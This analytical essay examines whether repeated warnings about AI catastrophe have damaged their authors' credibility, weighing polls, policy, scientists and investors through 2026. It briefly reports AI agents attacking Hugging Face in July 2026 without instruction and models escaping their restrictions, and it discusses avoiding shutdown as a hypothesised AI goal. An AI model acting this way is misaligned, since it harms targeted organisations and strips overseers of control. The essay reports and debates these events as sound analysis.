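The rival account follows from the same rule. Suppose people who fear losing control of AI had given a 50% chance that AI agents would attack a real company by 2026 without being told to, while sceptics had given a 10% chance. The July attack would then multiply the odds that the worried view is right by five, and someone who had given that view a 10% chance should now give it about 36%. A sceptic who says, as Cal Newport did, that anyone should have expected the attack has no reason to change their mind. Much of the argument over whether events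 have vindicated the warnings is about what each side had predicted, and hardly anyone had written down a probability.

### The alarms since 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could add several plausible paragraphs to a piece of text. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and journalists wrote headlines calling the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI then published increasingly large versions. When it released the full one in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

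GPT-2 fits the cry-wolf account better than any later episode, because OpenAI warned of a specific danger that didn't appear. Stronger models have since made machine-written spam and propaganda common, so OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading. But it was wrong about GPT-2, and people who remembered the headlines had some reason to discount its next warning.

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, recalls its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" and notes that the alarm of 2026 sounds similar. No leading company paused, and Musk launched xAI in July 2023. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a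 one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Neither letter gave a date or a probability, so nobody can score them as forecasts. They probably lost more credibility because the signatories went on building AI. But that is weak evidence of whether the signatories meant what they signed. Many insiders believe that careful people have to reach powerful AI before careless ones do, and someone who believes that would keep building, just as someone who only wanted the money would.

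OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 after months of promotion, and many users found it disappointing. Two officials in the Trump administration treated the reaction as evidence against the warnings. David Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company's model had improved itself and left the others behind. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong".

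Critics were right that no runaway had happened, but hardly anyone had forecast one for the summer of 2025. Even *AI 2027* placed it two years later. GPT-5 was on the existing trend in Epoch AI's index, though it fell short of OpenAI's advertising. People who warned about AI lost credibility as a result, because the advertising and the warnings were both based on the idea that AI will soon be very powerful, and listeners don't distinguish between the two.

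The next big alarm came in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, resigned from Anthropic with a long post on X. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and thought neither company was acting responsibly. He believed that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were locked in a race.

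Two senior people still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on overseeing models, said that more senior employees were more concerned.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention surged, and grew again when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

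In the table's terms, Coxon looks like a source with a low false-alarm rate. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he would gain nothing from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, however, which might gain from the same excitement.

Coxon gave up money, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been mistaken. He also wasn't a whistleblower in the usual sense, since he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so later. He mostly offered an informed opinion, and Jones is right that he gave little detail on how extinction would happen. Listeners who wanted evidence had to look to the reports on the July attack and, from November, to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models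 about twice as fast.

In *Hyster-AI*, Higgins (2026) links to METR's assessment and grants that self-improving AI is concerning "on the face of it", but still calls the fear of it an unfounded panic.

### Criti-hype and the share sale

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The essay was mostly about journalists and academics who believed companies' boasts and recast them as dire warnings. In 2026 several writers applied the word to the companies' own staff.

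Richard Seymour criticizes these warnings in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that people like Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but objects to their reasoning. He argues that researchers describe a model as having goals because this helps them predict what it will do, then treat those goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Seymour thinks a language model no more has goals than a thermostat does, so the story of an AI that turns against people depends on mistaking a useful description for a real cause.

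This would be a serious problem for someone whose argument for the danger relied only on the idea of a goal. It matters less for the July attack, because Hugging Face had to rebuild its security whatever we call what the agents were pursuing. In Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, Josh Marshall sensibly avoids the dispute by ignoring what people say the programs wanted and looking only at what they did. He distrusts many of those raising the alarm, but concludes that agents often do unacceptable things that their makers can't predict.

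Serazio's version of the argument is that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. A true warning can therefore also work as an advertisement, even if no one intends it to.

The timing made people suspicious. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale in June. Coxon resigned in September, when Nolan reported that the company hoped for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. It listed on November 19. Jones writes that when a new catastrophe arrives, it is hard to tell whether it is real or "an IPO lurks around the corner".

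However, the share sale can't explain why the warnings exist, because they began years before there were any shares to sell to the public. Seymour points out that Musk was already saying such things to promote OpenAI in its early years, and that Dario Amodei made similar claims before founding Anthropic. The sale explains at most why the warnings got louder. But this doesn't rule out the broader suspicion that frightening talk has helped AI companies raise money since the beginning.

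*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation for why fear and investment grew together. ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the investment then made others worry about where it would lead. On that view, investment would have grown even without the warnings.

The usual reply to the criti-hype argument is that no sensible company would advertise this way, because talk of extinction invites regulation and frightens customers away. There is some evidence for the claim about regulation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 and lifted the restrictions within weeks, the November elections favoured candidates who backed regulation, and AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control. Nobody can say how much of this the warnings caused, but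 a company would not want any of these outcomes from its marketing.

Regulation may benefit the leading companies in other ways, though. Jones suspects they want rules that raise their rivals' costs. Marshall notes that a slowdown would more or less keep the current leaders ahead and let them postpone expensive research while they prepare to sell shares.

There is almost no evidence for the half of the claim about customers. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans are worried about AI, and that worry is about as common among people who use it every day (48%). Those daily users, at least, have not stopped using it. But a business that buys office software wants a model that follows instructions, and the warnings are about models that don't. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence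 is unlikely to help sell its models.

凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises a discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch, who also disagreed about this. Kirsten Korosec thought that each report of a model escaping its restrictions also advertised the model's ability, even if nobody intended it to. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents didn't look packaged for publicity, and that the companies seemed not to have fully mastered their own models. Both can be right, because a company that loses control of its agents has made a mistake but may still impress investors.

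### What the polls measure

In the polls, public belief in the danger neither fell as warnings accumulated, as the cry-wolf account implies it should have, nor jumped in September 2026, as the other account implies.

In December 2025, YouGov found that 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, including 39% who were very concerned. Three weeks after Coxon's post, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The questions and methods differ, so the four-point drop means little. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's widely read resignation both came between the two surveys, but concern was about the same afterwards. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports similar results from a September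 Politico poll, but the "now" in its title is misleading because a majority were already worried nine months earlier.

Perhaps the public was already too worried to become much more so. Attention may also have risen sharply without opinions changing, as one would expect in a preference cascade.

In the same Quinnipiac survey, 74% of adults had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders, and only 3% had a lot. Since 73% were worried about human survival, at least 47% must have been both worried and distrustful (73 + 74 − 100). These people's distrust does not mean that false alarms have led them to dismiss the danger. They may believe a company's warning that its product might kill everyone, and trust its leaders less because they keep making it.

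The distrust also predates the latest warnings. Public Citizen lists an August 2023 poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. People also have other reasons for it. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% of Americans thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. Yet 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so most people were not simply hostile.

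Dario Amodei talks about the dangers of AI more than most chief executives, but this doesn't seem to have earned him much trust. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that in August, before Coxon resigned, more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. The figure was about 70% for Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The gap is small, and some respondents may have said they didn't trust Amodei because they had never heard of him.

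Pollsters rarely repeat a question about AI companies word for word, so trends are harder to find than single results. In Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes, but the question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but people can be angry about jobs or data centres without having any opinion on rogue agents.

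There is even less evidence on trust in scientists. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats differ in how far they trust scientists working on AI to keep the public's interests in mind, and that its results are broadly similar to those of 2022. This doesn't support the idea that trust has collapsed. But no poll seems to distinguish scientists employed by AI companies from those at universities, or those who warn of catastrophe from those who don't. Those comparisons are needed to show whether warnings have damaged anyone's credibility.

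Most of these polls are American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 30 countries and finds that Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their governments to regulate it, so the American figures are not a reliable guide to opinion in other countries.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Critics of extinction talk, including Seymour and Jones, also say that it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as bias, copyright theft and environmental damage. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim among individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines about AI. The headlines described a catastrophic threat, immediate harms or benefits.

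*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, reports that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. People can evidently worry more about one danger without worrying less about another.

The experiments are limited because participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from reading such headlines for years. Attention may also work differently in institutions than in individuals. A parliamentary committee has a fixed number of sitting days, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both extinction risk and bias in hiring software. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can draw attention away from documented harms. Nobody has tested that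 claim with nearly the rigour of the headline experiments.

*Examining Popular Arguments* adds that the leading companies don't behave as if they were using extinction to distract from immediate harms. Their public statements show strong concern about those harms, because they can damage a brand.

The experiments also leave this section's main question open. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether people believe a warning, but not how a failed warning affects belief in the next one. Researchers could test this by showing some participants past AI alarms that came to nothing and others alarms that proved right, then giving both groups the same new warning.

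Polls suggest that people distinguish between different dangers from AI. After months of news about agents, Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

### Policymakers

Policymakers are seldom polled on their beliefs, so we have to judge those beliefs by what they do. Their record since 2023 doesn't fit a steady loss of the field's credibility. A few months after the 2023 letters came out, Britain held an international summit on AI safety and set up the institute now called AISI. In August 2025 officials in Washington declared the warnings refuted. Thirteen months later the same administration received AI executives at the White House, and six companies signed its safety accord.

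In September 2026, members of Congress, including Senator Bernie Sanders, proposed a ban on developing superintelligent AI. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) links the mood to the summer's security breaches, Coxon, and a letter from AI company employees. These all came within about ten weeks, so we can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the events.

Voters gave politicians another reason to act. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% found the pace too fast. A senator who thinks the talk of extinction is nonsense could still vote for regulation because it is popular, so bills are weak evidence of what their sponsors believe.

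### Scientists

AI researchers were worried before most of these alarms. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. When the question specifically mentioned losing control of AI, the figure was 10%, close to Hubinger's. A larger survey by the same group in late 2023, after both open letters, again found a median of 5%, so the letters seem not to have changed researchers' estimates. Nobody has published a comparable survey since the attack on Hugging Face.

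In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. That is a lot of signatures for a letter their employers might dislike, but it doesn't show how many colleagues read the letter and disagreed.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer to testing what persuades experts. It randomly assigned each expert one of four texts to read. The texts were a piece by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook; a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; an older warning by Bill Joy that concentrated on other technologies; and a magazine article on AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. This design can show whether a respected author or a vivid story persuades specialists more, but not whether they have grown tired of warnings,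 because each expert read only one text.

### Investors

Investors seem to have been the least troubled. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), an analyst at the rating agency S&P answered "No" when asked whether he cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. Singh also welcomed the publicity just before a share sale.

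This is the best direct support for the criti-hype argument because it comes from people whose job is to value such companies, but it is only a handful of interviews. Paul Kedrosky, another investor, told Peck that opinions were "all over the map", and that some feared the government would respond to the talk of doom by taking a stake in Anthropic, diluting other shareholders. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that erased much of the market value of CrowdStrike, a security company.

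A warning in a prospectus should worry investors less than one in a resignation letter. Companies that sell shares have a legal incentive to list even remote dangers, so that buyers can't later claim they weren't told. A prospectus is therefore very likely to contain a warning even when the danger isn't real.

Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The warnings clearly hadn't scared buyers off, but the rise doesn't show that they attracted any, since the company's very fast revenue growth could also explain it. Researchers could normally look for an effect by comparing a company's share price just before and just after a warning. They can't do this for the most prominent warning because Anthropic had no public share price when Coxon resigned.
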